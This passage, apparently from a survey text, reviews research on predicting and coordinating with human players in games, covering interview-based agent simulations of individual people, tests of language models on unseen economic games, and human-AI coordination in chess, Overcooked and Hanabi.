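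Participants completed the same surveys and games twice, two weeks apart. Park and colleagues normalised each agent's accuracy by dividing it by the person's own consistency. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the agents matched 68.85% of people's answers, while people matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The average normalised accuracy was 0.85. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interviews helped.

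Dividing accuracy by consistency adjusts for answers that people change at random, but accuracy can exceed consistency. Someone who cooperates at random 60% of the time repeats their choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always predicts cooperation is right 60% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.60/0.52, or 1.15. The score also depends on the questions. The agents were 97% accurate on marital status, which is likely to come up in a life story, but only 47% accurate on whether most people can be trusted.

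In a revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, agents built from interviews score 83%, those built from surveys 82% and those built from both 86%, compared with 74% for those built from demographic details alone. The first version reported a much larger advantage for interviews over surveys and experiments (0.85 to 0.76) in a test with 100 participants.

The results for economic games were much weaker. Participants played the dictator game, both roles in the trust game, a public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that one game would determine a cash bonus. Park and colleagues report a normalised correlation of 0.66, but agents based on interviews did not do significantly better than agents given only demographic details.

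Even the 0.66 says little about differences between people. The researchers calculated a correlation across the five games for each person and then averaged the results. If most people give 30% of their money in one game and 70% in another, an agent that predicts 30% and 70% for everyone will score well. The paper's supplement also gives correlations across people within each game, which show whether the agents knew who was more generous or cooperative than others:

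| Game | Correlation across people | Average error, as a share of the possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.11 | 23% |
| Trust game, sending money | 0.08 | 35% |
| Trust game, returning money | 0.03 | 17% |
| Public goods game | −0.05 | 52% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 36% |

In the public goods game, the agents did worse than a constant guess that everyone contributes half, which can never be wrong by more than 50% of the range. People's behaviour in that game was not very stable to begin with. Their own contributions two weeks apart correlated at only about 0.07, judging by the ratios in the supplement. The same calculation gives about 0.46 for the dictator game, so people differed in a fairly stable way there, but the agents missed most of these differences.

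### Later tests of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies on topics ranging from fairness to luxury goods, including tasks from behavioural economics. They built a digital twin of each participant from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions and their choices in trust and dictator games. The same people then took part in the new studies, and the researchers compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes.

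| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the possible range, so even random answers score well. By this measure, adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic details did not significantly improve predictions. The added answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. These averages cover many kinds of question, so twins may do better or worse in strategic games.

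What people say about themselves may be a weak guide to how they play for money. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) compared survey answers with paid experimental choices by almost 2,000 people in five countries. Many answers were related to the choices, but the relationship varied in strength and was sometimes weak. Asking people what they would do in a hypothetical version of the same experiment consistently worked best. Asking about the game itself, or recording choices in similar games, is therefore a better first step in predicting a person's play than a two-hour interview about their life.

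### Consent, identification and impersonation

Park and colleagues asked participants for permission to build agents modelled on them. They warned that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from the interviews than current ones can. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask for their data to be removed. Researchers can obtain group results on fixed tasks fairly freely but need approval to question individual agents, and Stanford plans to log how researchers use the system. The worst case that Park and colleagues describe is someone manipulating an agent's answers and attributing defamatory statements to the real person.

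The chess researchers used public games without asking each player. McIlroy-Young and colleagues removed usernames, but this gives little protection because their results show that players can be identified from their moves. They warn that similar methods could expose people who want to stay anonymous, and that an opponent could practise against a model of a particular person before playing them. Personal models could also help cheats avoid detection by playing like a real human.

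Personal models once needed thousands of games from each player, and few players had left that much data. Maia4All's matching network identified the right player from 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, using about 20 games.

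## Testing in games the model has not seen

Every test of the chess models used more chess games. Such tests are enough for a chess tutor, but a company planning a new kind of auction has no records of anyone bidding in it. The company needs a model that can predict behaviour in a game it was not trained on, and perhaps for different people too.

Researchers can run four kinds of test, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest:

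| What changes | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| The choices | Fit the model to some players' choices in a game and predict other players' choices in it | The model can stand in for more data from the same game |
| The game, but not its type | Fit the model to some payoff tables and predict play in others | The model has learned how choices depend on payoffs, within the range of the training games |
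| The type of game | Fit the model to dictator games and predict contributions in a public goods game | The model has captured motives or reasoning that people bring to different games |
| The population | Fit the model to students and predict farmers | The patterns hold beyond the group that supplied the data |

A study can change several of these at once, but if the model then fails, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

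### What a language model may already know

Holding out data works only if the model has never seen them. A language model may have been trained on the article that reports an experiment, so it could forecast ultimatum offers by recalling the published average. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers rarely check for this. They cite a review of 53 studies, only one of which tested language models on new scenarios.

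The simplest check is to ask the model what it remembers, as Gao and colleagues did with the instructions for the 11–20 game. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 papers. The model reported recalling 14 of them, but its figures for the size of the main effect were never within 0.2 standard deviations of the original, so it was probably not copying exact results. But this check can miss vaguer knowledge. A model that has only picked up the idea that people refuse low offers could not recite any figures, yet it would still have an advantage in predicting an experiment that tests this.

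Researchers can also change a famous game so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes one version of each game with a new story but the same payoffs, and another with different payoffs. In the altered 11–20 game, the bonus goes to a player who asks for more than the other instead of less. In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who refuses gets 40 points, so accepting an offer of 30 leaves the responder 10 points worse off than refusing. Models playing each other might never make such an offer, so the researchers also gave every responder the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each.

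A model whose answers change with the new payoffs is not just repeating a remembered answer. It may still predict people badly, because people may follow their habits when the payoffs change, so testing its predictions requires human data from the altered game. A model's answers may also depend on how the task is worded. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure how well a model's answers to some descriptions of a task predict its answers to another.

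Newly invented games have no published results for a model to memorise. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), people and models judged 121 board games, most of them never published, before anyone played them. But all of the games are variants of noughts and crosses, so a model can still draw on its training data about that game. People can also draw on what they know about it, so the comparison is still fair, but the results may not extend to less familiar games.

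Simulated participants also cost so little that a researcher can try many prompts and report only those that happened to match people. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis in advance. If they also record the forecasts before any human data exist, they can't have chosen prompts to fit the results, and the results can't have been in the model's training data. A forecast that meets this standard can still be easy, for example if the new game differs from an old one only in its numbers.

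### Agents built from one small experiment

Benjamin Manning and John Horton combined several of these checks in *General Social Agents*. Their agents are copies of GPT-4o instructed to behave in a certain way. In one of their examples, the instruction "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" could match people's offers in a $20 dictator game, but it makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. "You are self-interested but fair" could match the same offers and also apply to the smaller sum.

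They built their agents from the 108 human answers to the 11–20 game:

1. They wrote ten instructions, most of them based on level-k theory, and had GPT-4o answer 100 times with each.
2. A program found the mixture of instructions whose answers were closest to people's. An instruction to vary between levels 1, 2 and 3 got a weight of 47%, and one covering levels 0 to 5 got 34%. Most of the rest went to picking low numbers at random.
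3. They tested this mixture, unchanged, on the two variants of the game described earlier.

The table gives the KL divergence, which is the amount by which a forecast's log loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast.

| Game | GPT-4o without instructions | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, used for fitting | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Bonus also for choosing 20 against 11 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Same cost for every number below 20 | 0.93 | 0.15 |

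For comparison, Manning and Horton fitted mixtures of instructions that had nothing to do with strategic reasoning. Instructions based on historical figures barely improved the fit, even after the program put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar. Ten agents that each always picked its own fixed number matched the original answers perfectly, but they predicted both variants worse than GPT-4o did without instructions.

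Manning and Horton then registered their plans for four new games, in which players choose from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7, and collected choices from 955 people online. The mixture's KL divergence was 53% to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without instructions. In two of the games, the mixture also predicted the new players better than the original human answers did. Even human data from almost the same game can predict another group imperfectly. The original players most often requested 17 shekels, which corresponds to 7 in the new version of the basic game, but the new players most often chose 8.

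### A random sample from 883,320 games

For a larger test, Manning and Horton defined a family of games by varying the range of numbers, the points for each number, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. In one game, players choose a number from 5 to 14 and score two points less than their number, and both get 10 more points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Some games reward coordination, while in others only one player can win the bonus. The family contains 883,320 games, nearly all new.

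They drew 1,500 games at random and registered the agents' answers and the main analysis before collecting any human data. They had built the agents months earlier. After exclusions, 4,249 people had each played one of 1,490 games, or about three people per game. That is far too few to judge the forecast for any single game, but the aim was to estimate the agents' average advantage over the whole family. The squared standard error of that average is

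(variance of the advantage between games + variance within games / people per game) / number of games

Suppose the two variances are 0.25 and 1, and 4,500 people are available. The standard error is 0.02 with three people in each of 1,500 games, and 0.04 with 30 people in each of 150 games. Using many games with few players in each is therefore the better design for this purpose.

People sometimes choose options that a forecast rules out, so Manning and Horton mixed 20% random choice into most of the forecasts. The table shows how many times more probability the agents gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did, on average.

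| Alternative forecast | Agents' advantage |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 1.22 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, average of 1.5 steps | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 |

The agents predicted best, however much random choice the forecasts included. But the first row implies that the other three alternatives all did worse than giving every option the same probability, so beating them is a modest result. In a game with ten options, equal probabilities give each option 10%, so an advantage of 1.22 means giving the chosen option about 12%.

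The cognitive hierarchy was also a weak version of that theory. It had no payoff-sensitive noise, and Manning and Horton took the average of 1.5 steps from earlier research because they had no data from these games. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated lower averages, which would have added more random players and, since equal probabilities did so well, probably improved the theory's score. This was also the only comparison that Manning and Horton had not registered in advance.

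The agents' most common answer matched 24% of people's choices, and their top three answers covered 53%. The games had between 6 and 21 options, so random guessing would have matched about 9% of choices with one guess and 26% with three. The agents predicted choices better than chance, but most individual choices remained hard to predict.

A mistake in removing duplicate games also affected the sample. Manning and Horton call it very minor, but the probabilities they report imply that seven of the 11 bonus rules supplied about 60% of the games instead of about 30%. The agents never did significantly worse than an alternative under any bonus rule, so the mistake probably did not change which forecast was best, though it may have changed the size of the agents' advantages.

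This is good evidence that the agents can predict how people play new games of a known, fairly broad type. But in every game, two people each choose a number once, so the results may not extend to bargaining or repeated play.

### Dividing money among three players

Manning and Horton repeated the procedure with choices about dividing money. This time they told each agent how much it cared, on a scale from 1 to 10, about the total payoff, its own payoff and equality. They searched for ratings that would reproduce people's choices in six dictator games, and found three sets that together came close. Agents with these ratings also predicted choices in 20 two-stage games better than GPT-4o did without instructions. The average error was 0.17 instead of 0.52 for the first player's choices, and 0.15 instead of 0.29 for the second player's.

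The improvement was smaller in eight new games in which one of three players chose between two ways of dividing money. The average gap between the shares of people and agents choosing option A (the mean absolute error) fell from 25.9 to 20.6 percentage points. Sampling error explains little of the remaining gap, because about 185 people made each choice and the standard error of the human share is therefore at most 4 points.

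Predicting a 50% split in every game might have been more accurate than using the agents. Manning and Horton describe people's choices as fairly evenly split, except in one game where everyone chose option A. The 50% forecast would be off by 50 percentage points in that game, but it would still beat the agents overall if the splits in the other seven games were, on average, within about 16 points of even. The three-player games are therefore weak evidence that the agents can predict people's choices in a new type of game.

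### Could the model have fitted anything?

A mixture of agents that each always pick one number could have matched any set of answers. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* calculates restrictiveness, the measure of flexibility described earlier, for theories of play in 466 games with three options per player:

1. Set minimal limits on plausible behaviour. For example, no more than a third of people may choose an option that is worse whatever the other player does.
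2. Within those limits, invent random choice shares for every game.
3. Fit the theory to the invented data, and divide its error by the error of a forecast that gives every option equal probability.
4. Repeat this for 100 sets of invented data and average the results.

Higher scores, up to 1, mean a theory is less flexible. The table also includes the result for prospect theory, which comes from lotteries and uses the lottery's average payout as the baseline.

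| Theory | Completeness on real choices | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 44% | 0.92 |
| Level-1 with noise | 73% | 0.93 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with noise | 73% | 0.82 |
| Prospect theory (lotteries) | 95% | 0.29 |

Level-1 with noise closes 73% of the gap on real choices but only about 7% on invented ones, so its success is evidence about how people play. Adding more levels of reasoning makes the theory more flexible without noticeably improving its fit. Prospect theory is far more flexible than any of the theories of play. The cognitive hierarchy without noise has low completeness, which is another sign that it was an easy theory for Manning and Horton's agents to beat.

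A theory can be as restrictive as possible and still be wrong, such as the theory that everyone always asks for 19 shekels. The score also depends on the limits set in the first step, which are a matter of judgement.

### When simple theories travel better

A more direct test is to fit a model to one set of data and use it to predict another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) defines three measures for this. Suppose a model fitted to one group of people has an error of 12 when it predicts a second group. Its error would be 10 if it were fitted to the second group directly, and the best available model would have an error of 8.

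- The transfer error is 12.
- The normalised transfer error is 12/8, or 1.5, which takes account of how predictable the second group is.
- The transfer deterioration is 12/10, or 1.2, which shows how much the model would gain from data on the second group.

The data came from 44 groups of participants who had stated what various lotteries were worth to them. Within the same group, flexible learning algorithms usually predicted better than economic theories, but only slightly. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% higher than that of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

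The results changed when each model was fitted to one group and tested on another. With the lowest and highest 5% of results left out, normalised transfer error ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest often did as well as prospect theory, but its largest errors were much larger.

Thirty of the groups came from a study that used almost the same lotteries in 30 countries. Among these groups, theories and flexible learners had practically the same transfer errors. The theories had an advantage only when the lotteries changed, so flexibility alone does not explain that advantage.

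Andrews and colleagues explain why with a small example. Suppose two models are trained only on the fact that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree learns to predict $3, while expected utility theory is fitted by estimating how much people dislike risk. The next lottery pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise. The tree still predicts $3, although the lottery pays at least $10, while the theory predicts just under $11. But if people in another country value the original lottery at $4, the tree and the theory both predict $3 and are equally wrong.

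A theory therefore helps most with situations outside the range of the training data. It helps little when the game stays the same but the people change, so predicting how a new population will behave usually requires data from that population. Even the advantage with new lotteries shrank when Andrews and colleagues fitted the models to three groups instead of one.

These results come from lotteries, but simple theories of games can also generalize poorly. Liang gives the example of level-1, which predicted poorly in games that an algorithm had generated to make it fail.

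### Strategy or surface patterns

Fine-tuning can teach a language model something general about games, but this may not help it predict people. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) reports that training on textbook economics problems carried over to interactive games. The paper suggests that rewarding correct answers gave the model a bias towards mutual best responses, as in a Nash equilibrium. If so, the model has learned some strategy, but it may predict that people will play closer to equilibrium than they do.

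*Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), a Princeton thesis, tests fine-tuning on human choices more directly. Twelve models predicted how people would choose in more than 2,400 two-by-two games, and none did as well as level-k theory with quantal response. Fine-tuning four of the models improved their predictions. When these four models chose actions themselves, their choice probabilities also moved closer to people's and to the equilibrium. However, their confidence fell by about the same amount in every game instead of adapting to each game's payoffs.

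A uniform drop in confidence can improve a model's score considerably. Suppose 65% of people choose the better option in one game and 95% do in another, and a model predicts 99% for both. If fine-tuning lowers both predictions to 80%, the average squared error falls from 0.059 to 0.023, although the model still makes the same prediction for both games. Researchers can check for this by raising the original model's temperature until its confidence matches the fine-tuned model's. If the original model then predicts equally well, the fine-tuned model has learned little about individual games. The thesis found the uniform change when the models played the games themselves, so they may have learned more about payoffs in the prediction task they were trained on.

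*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tests two kinds of transfer in models fine-tuned to predict the beliefs of simulated listeners who respond to evidence in biased ways. The models also improved on listeners whose biases were stronger or weaker than those in the training data. Results were uneven for kinds of listener left out of training, best for those who updated their beliefs correctly and worst for those who believed what they wanted to believe. A sales assistant trained on customers who overreact to evidence might therefore still fail with customers who ignore evidence they dislike.

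## Testing the model by letting it play

A model can predict recorded moves well and still not play like a person. The best chess model from Monroe and colleagues picks the human's move 57.1% of the time, but human players' moves led to every position it was tested on. After a wrong prediction, the test moves on to another position from a human game. In live play, the model has to continue from its own moves, including any a person wouldn't have made, and the other player reacts to them.

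Small errors add up quickly. Suppose a behaviour-cloned model plays a game of 400 steps and has a 1% chance at each step of doing something no person would do. In a test on recorded play, it would look human-like 99% of the time. But if each slip leads to situations that are absent from its training data, and the model never recovers, the chance that it is still in familiar situations after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, which is 37% after 100 steps and 2% after 400. On average, it spends only 97 of the 400 steps in familiar situations. If it instead recovers from each slip in about ten steps, it spends about 91% of the game in familiar situations, so the ability to recover matters as much as the error rate.

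A model that predicts human moves well can still play better or worse than the people it imitates. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, point out that the Maia network trained on 1900-rated chess players appears to play clearly worse than they do, except in very fast games. The weakest Maia networks, when they always choose the most probable move, appear to play better than the people they imitate, because different players' mistakes average out.

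### Cooking with a partner

Misjudging another player does more harm in a cooperative game than in a competitive one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small examples. In the competitive game, an agent that expects its opponent to play perfectly chooses an option that guarantees 3 points, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an agent that expects its partner to play perfectly aims for 8 points, but they get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

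Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, and the pair scores 20 points. The five kitchens present different problems:

| Kitchen | What the cooks have to do |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoid bumping into each other in a small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Divide the work so that each does the jobs closest to them |
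| Coordination Ring | Agree on whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | Pass things across a counter, since neither can make and serve soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Notice that passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round |

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained two behaviour-cloned models on separate halves of the data. One served as a training partner for an agent, and the other stood in for a person in tests. The cloned models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a model act at random after three steps in the same place.

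The experiment compared an agent trained with the cloned model to agents trained by self-play or in a small population of other agents. The agents trained without human data scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the human stand-in. The agent trained with the cloned model did much better with the stand-in. It was also a better partner than the cloned model, so predicting people and responding to the prediction worked better than imitating them.

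Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with the cloned model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In some kitchens, it scored significantly more with a person than two people did together.

In Coordination Ring, the agents trained without human data usually expected their partner to walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, and waited beside it while its human partner filled the other. People gradually learned these habits and worked around them, but the stand-in used in simulation could not. This may be why training with human data helped less with real partners than in simulation.

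The benefit also depended on how good the human model was. A planning agent worked well when it had an exact copy of the stand-in it was playing with, but it got stuck in loops when it planned with the other cloned model, even though both models were trained on the same kind of human data.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The cloned model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so it may have helped its training partner just by exposing it to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but if it were true, agents might not need human data.

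### Varied partners instead of human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this possibility with a method called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that different agents developed different habits.
2. They kept three versions of each agent, from the beginning, middle and end of training, to represent beginners, average players and experts.
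3. They trained a new agent to score as well as possible with all 96 of these partners.

The agent trained with varied partners was compared with others trained by self-play, in a population, or with a behaviour-cloned human model. Each of 114 people played 20 one-minute games with various agents. The agent trained with varied partners had the highest average score, and people preferred it to each of the others, though the preference over the one trained with the human model was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

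The agent needed to train with unskilled partners as well as skilled ones. When Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with only the fully trained partners, its average with a human stand-in fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7. An agent that has worked only with experts has not learned how to act when its partner stands still, which people often do.

This is good evidence that an agent can cooperate with people without learning from records of their play. It is weaker evidence that human data are unhelpful, because the experiment compared 96 varied partners with a single cloned one. The cloned model also learned from a third less data per kitchen than Carroll and colleagues' model, and was weaker in two of the five kitchens. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) does this by training a model to generate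 varied partners and then fine-tuning it on a limited amount of human data.

Varying the kitchens helps too. Carroll and colleagues had suspected that an agent trained in many kitchens would have to learn more general ways of coordinating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They also trained their agent to predict the game's next state, which requires anticipating the partner's actions. Without this prediction task, the agent worked less well with unfamiliar AI partners.

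In a test with 73 people in two kitchens, their agent scored higher than agents trained by five other methods. It had never seen those kitchens, while four of the others had trained in them. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. None of the six methods trained on human data, so the result shows which kind of variety works best but not whether human data would help.

### Hanabi and shared conventions

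A sensible, flexible cook can succeed with most partners in Overcooked. Hanabi is harder because it also depends on shared conventions. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and try to build a stack of cards from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. They can communicate only through a limited number of hints, such as "these two cards are red". The highest score is 25, and under the usual test rules a team that misplays three cards scores zero. Agents trained by self-play invent private codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess.

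People have conventions of their own. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) compares how often people's plays failed with how often those plays would be expected to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Pairs of people on the website hanab.live failed on 5.3% of their plays, which was 26.2 percentage points below the expected rate. If they had always played the card that looked safest on the literal information, they would have failed on 15.6%. They were therefore getting information from their partners' choices beyond the literal content of the hints.

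In another set of games, people played with one of three AI agents, and how often their plays failed depended heavily on the agent. People's plays failed 34.4% of the time with an agent that ignored intentions when choosing hints, but only 14.4% of the time with one that chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do. Based on the literal information alone, the cards people played looked about equally risky with both agents. Two participants made more than half of these plays, but the difference also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same participants with different agents.

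Testing every new agent with people is expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human players from more than 100,000 two-player games on hanab.live. They first cloned the players' behaviour, then improved the clones through self-play with a penalty for departing from the cloned behaviour. The self-play cut the share of zero-score games from between 11% and 18% to 0.1% or less, but it also lowered accuracy in predicting human moves, by 3 percentage points for one stand-in and 8 for the other, to 63%.

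Other researchers can train agents on a small public sample of the games and submit them to play with the stand-ins. They can also test how well their agents predict human actions in unseen games. Dizdarević and colleagues' own entries show how little the two results have to do with each other:

| Method | Two-player human games used | Average score with stand-ins | Log loss on human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
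| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Agent trained with a cloned model | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Cloning, then penalised self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Cloning alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Agent trained with a cloned model | full dataset | 22.59 | 5.00 |

Cloning alone predicted people best of these five but had by far the lowest score. Accumulated errors are very damaging in Hanabi. A two-player game lasts about 65 turns, so a team that misplays a card on 2% of its turns loses all its points in 14% of games, and one that does so on 5% of its turns loses them in 64%. The agents trained with a cloned model play well but predict people worse than an even spread over the 20 possible actions, which has a log loss of about 3.0, because they learned how to play with a human partner rather than how a person would play.

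Off-belief learning scored highest among the methods limited to the public data, although it used none of that data. It works in levels, like level-k reasoning. An agent at the first level assumes that its partner's past actions were random, so it reads hints only literally. An agent at each higher level interprets past actions as if an agent one level below had chosen them.

With the full dataset, the agent trained with a cloned model did even better. The comparison favours this agent because the stand-ins learned from the same games as the cloned model. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the stand-ins with real people.

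### Where the dispute over human data stands

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked leading language models to write programs that would cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and gave each model two hours to test and revise its program. In some runs, the models also received a written guide to the basic conventions that hanab.live players use. The researchers then trained neural networks by self-play, with a penalty for departing from one of these convention-following programs. They tested these networks with Dizdarević and colleagues' stand-ins and with a bot that follows the conventions by fixed rules.

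| Agent | Score with human-trained stand-ins | Score with rule-following bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning scored very well with one stand-in for human players and very poorly with the other, so a good score with a single stand-in is weak evidence that an agent will work well with people. The combined method did best with both stand-ins, but no people took part in these tests.

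Researchers have disagreed about whether agents need human data, and the answer appears to depend on the game. In Overcooked, agents trained with varied partners and no human data work well with real people. In Hanabi, where success depends on conventions that a group could have chosen differently, the best results come from agents that use human information, either from a large set of games or from a written guide.

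Language models are also hard to class as trained with or without human data, because they have learned from a huge amount of human writing even if nobody gives them records of a game. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models were recalling solutions from that writing. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens in a newer Overcooked test, but its programs still coordinated with separately written programs better than earlier methods did. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the result, though a general sense of how people share work might. To settle the question, real people would need to play with the best agents of each kind, including one trained with an accurate and varied model of human players.

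### Search that stays close to human play

When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added search to Maia, it predicted human moves less accurately. Jacob and colleagues found that search can improve both prediction and strength if the program pays a penalty for departing from human play. The program chooses its policy π, the probability it gives to each action, to maximise

expected reward − λ × D(π, τ)

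Here τ is the policy of a model cloned from people, D is the KL divergence between the two policies, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If Q(a) is the estimated reward for action a, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people play move A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and the estimated chances of winning are 50%, 60% and 70%. With λ = 0.1, the program plays A 35% of the time, B 61% and C 4%. Without the penalty, it would always play C, which people hardly ever choose.

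This is the same formula that described how training for approval changes a language model. Rewarding what raters like could pull that model away from what people do, but rewarding wins can move this one closer to the players, because they were also trying to win.

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which approximates a similar objective with a slightly different measure of distance. The search explores continuations one at a time, favouring moves that have led to good results or to which the human model assigns a high probability. The table shows how often the program's top-ranked move matched the human's.

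| Players predicted | Human model alone | Search with the best penalty tested | Search with the smallest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search made the programs only slightly more accurate but much stronger. Some settings won more than 90% of games against the human model alone while also predicting people better. In chess, search improved predictions most for the strongest players, who probably calculate further ahead. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people, so they could not confirm that a program was as strong as the players it imitated. Carlson describes how Allie, the chess model that reads a whole game as a sequence of moves, searches for longer in positions where it predicts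 that a person would think for longer.

In the board game Diplomacy, several players choose their moves at the same time, so tree search does not work. Jacob and colleagues developed a method that repeatedly simulates all the players' choices and shifts each player towards actions that would have done better, again with a penalty for departing from human play. In a version of the game without communication, the method predicted human actions as accurately as the cloned model did and played substantially better. Similar methods without the penalty predicted human actions poorly.

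*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested this kind of search with human partners in Hanabi. Random usernames and deliberate delays hid which players were machines. With unfamiliar partners, both the search agent and an agent trained with a cloned model scored higher than human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. But when the partner was another expert, the human experts scored clearly higher than the agents. The groups were small, so the size of that difference is uncertain, but it is consistent with experts sharing conventions that the agents had only partly learned.

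### Knowing what a partner will do and acting on it

A model may predict its partner's moves correctly and still choose badly. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 and two older models, all now obsolete, play ten-round games with each other and with simple programs that imitated human strategies.

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. When told in the instructions that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate in the third round. People are also more forgiving when they know the other player can make mistakes.

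GPT-4 had more trouble with a game in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. A player might get 3 points when both choose that player's favourite, 2 when both choose the other's favourite, and nothing when they choose differently. People often take turns, which gives each player 25 points over ten rounds. If one player takes turns but the other always chooses their own favourite, they match in only five rounds, so the stubborn player gets 15 points and the other gets 10.

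Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a program that took turns. It could predict the program's choices but did not use the predictions. It coordinated better when the prompt asked it to predict the other player's choice before making its own. A similar prompt raised GPT-4.1's score in the employer-employee game described earlier. Testing only a model's forecasts would miss this weakness, and a researcher who saw only its play might wrongly conclude that it does not understand its partner.

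The partners in these tests were all machines, but Akata and colleagues also ran an experiment with people, which supplied the repeated matrix games described earlier.

### Comparing broad habits in a team game

Comparing single actions in a fast video game reveals little, because two players can press different buttons while doing much the same thing. In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) compared broader habits in Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game in which two teams of four fight while collecting and delivering power cells. They analysed more than 100,000 human games and trained a behaviour-cloned agent on about 7,900 hours of play. The agent predicted the player's controller inputs from screen images.

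Sharma and colleagues then defined tasks that a player could take up in certain situations. For example, when a healthy enemy is nearby, a player can attack or run away. For every moment when both were possible, they recorded whether the player did either and how soon. They used these records to place players on three scales: fighting or fleeing, exploring or exploiting what they had already found, and playing alone or with others.

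People varied widely on the first two scales and often played with or against others. The cloned agent behaved much more uniformly, rarely completed attacks and mostly played alone. Each person's result was an average over at least three games, whereas each of the agent's results came from a single one-minute run. Chance should therefore have made the agent look more varied than people, so its uniformity is unlikely to be due to how the researchers measured it.

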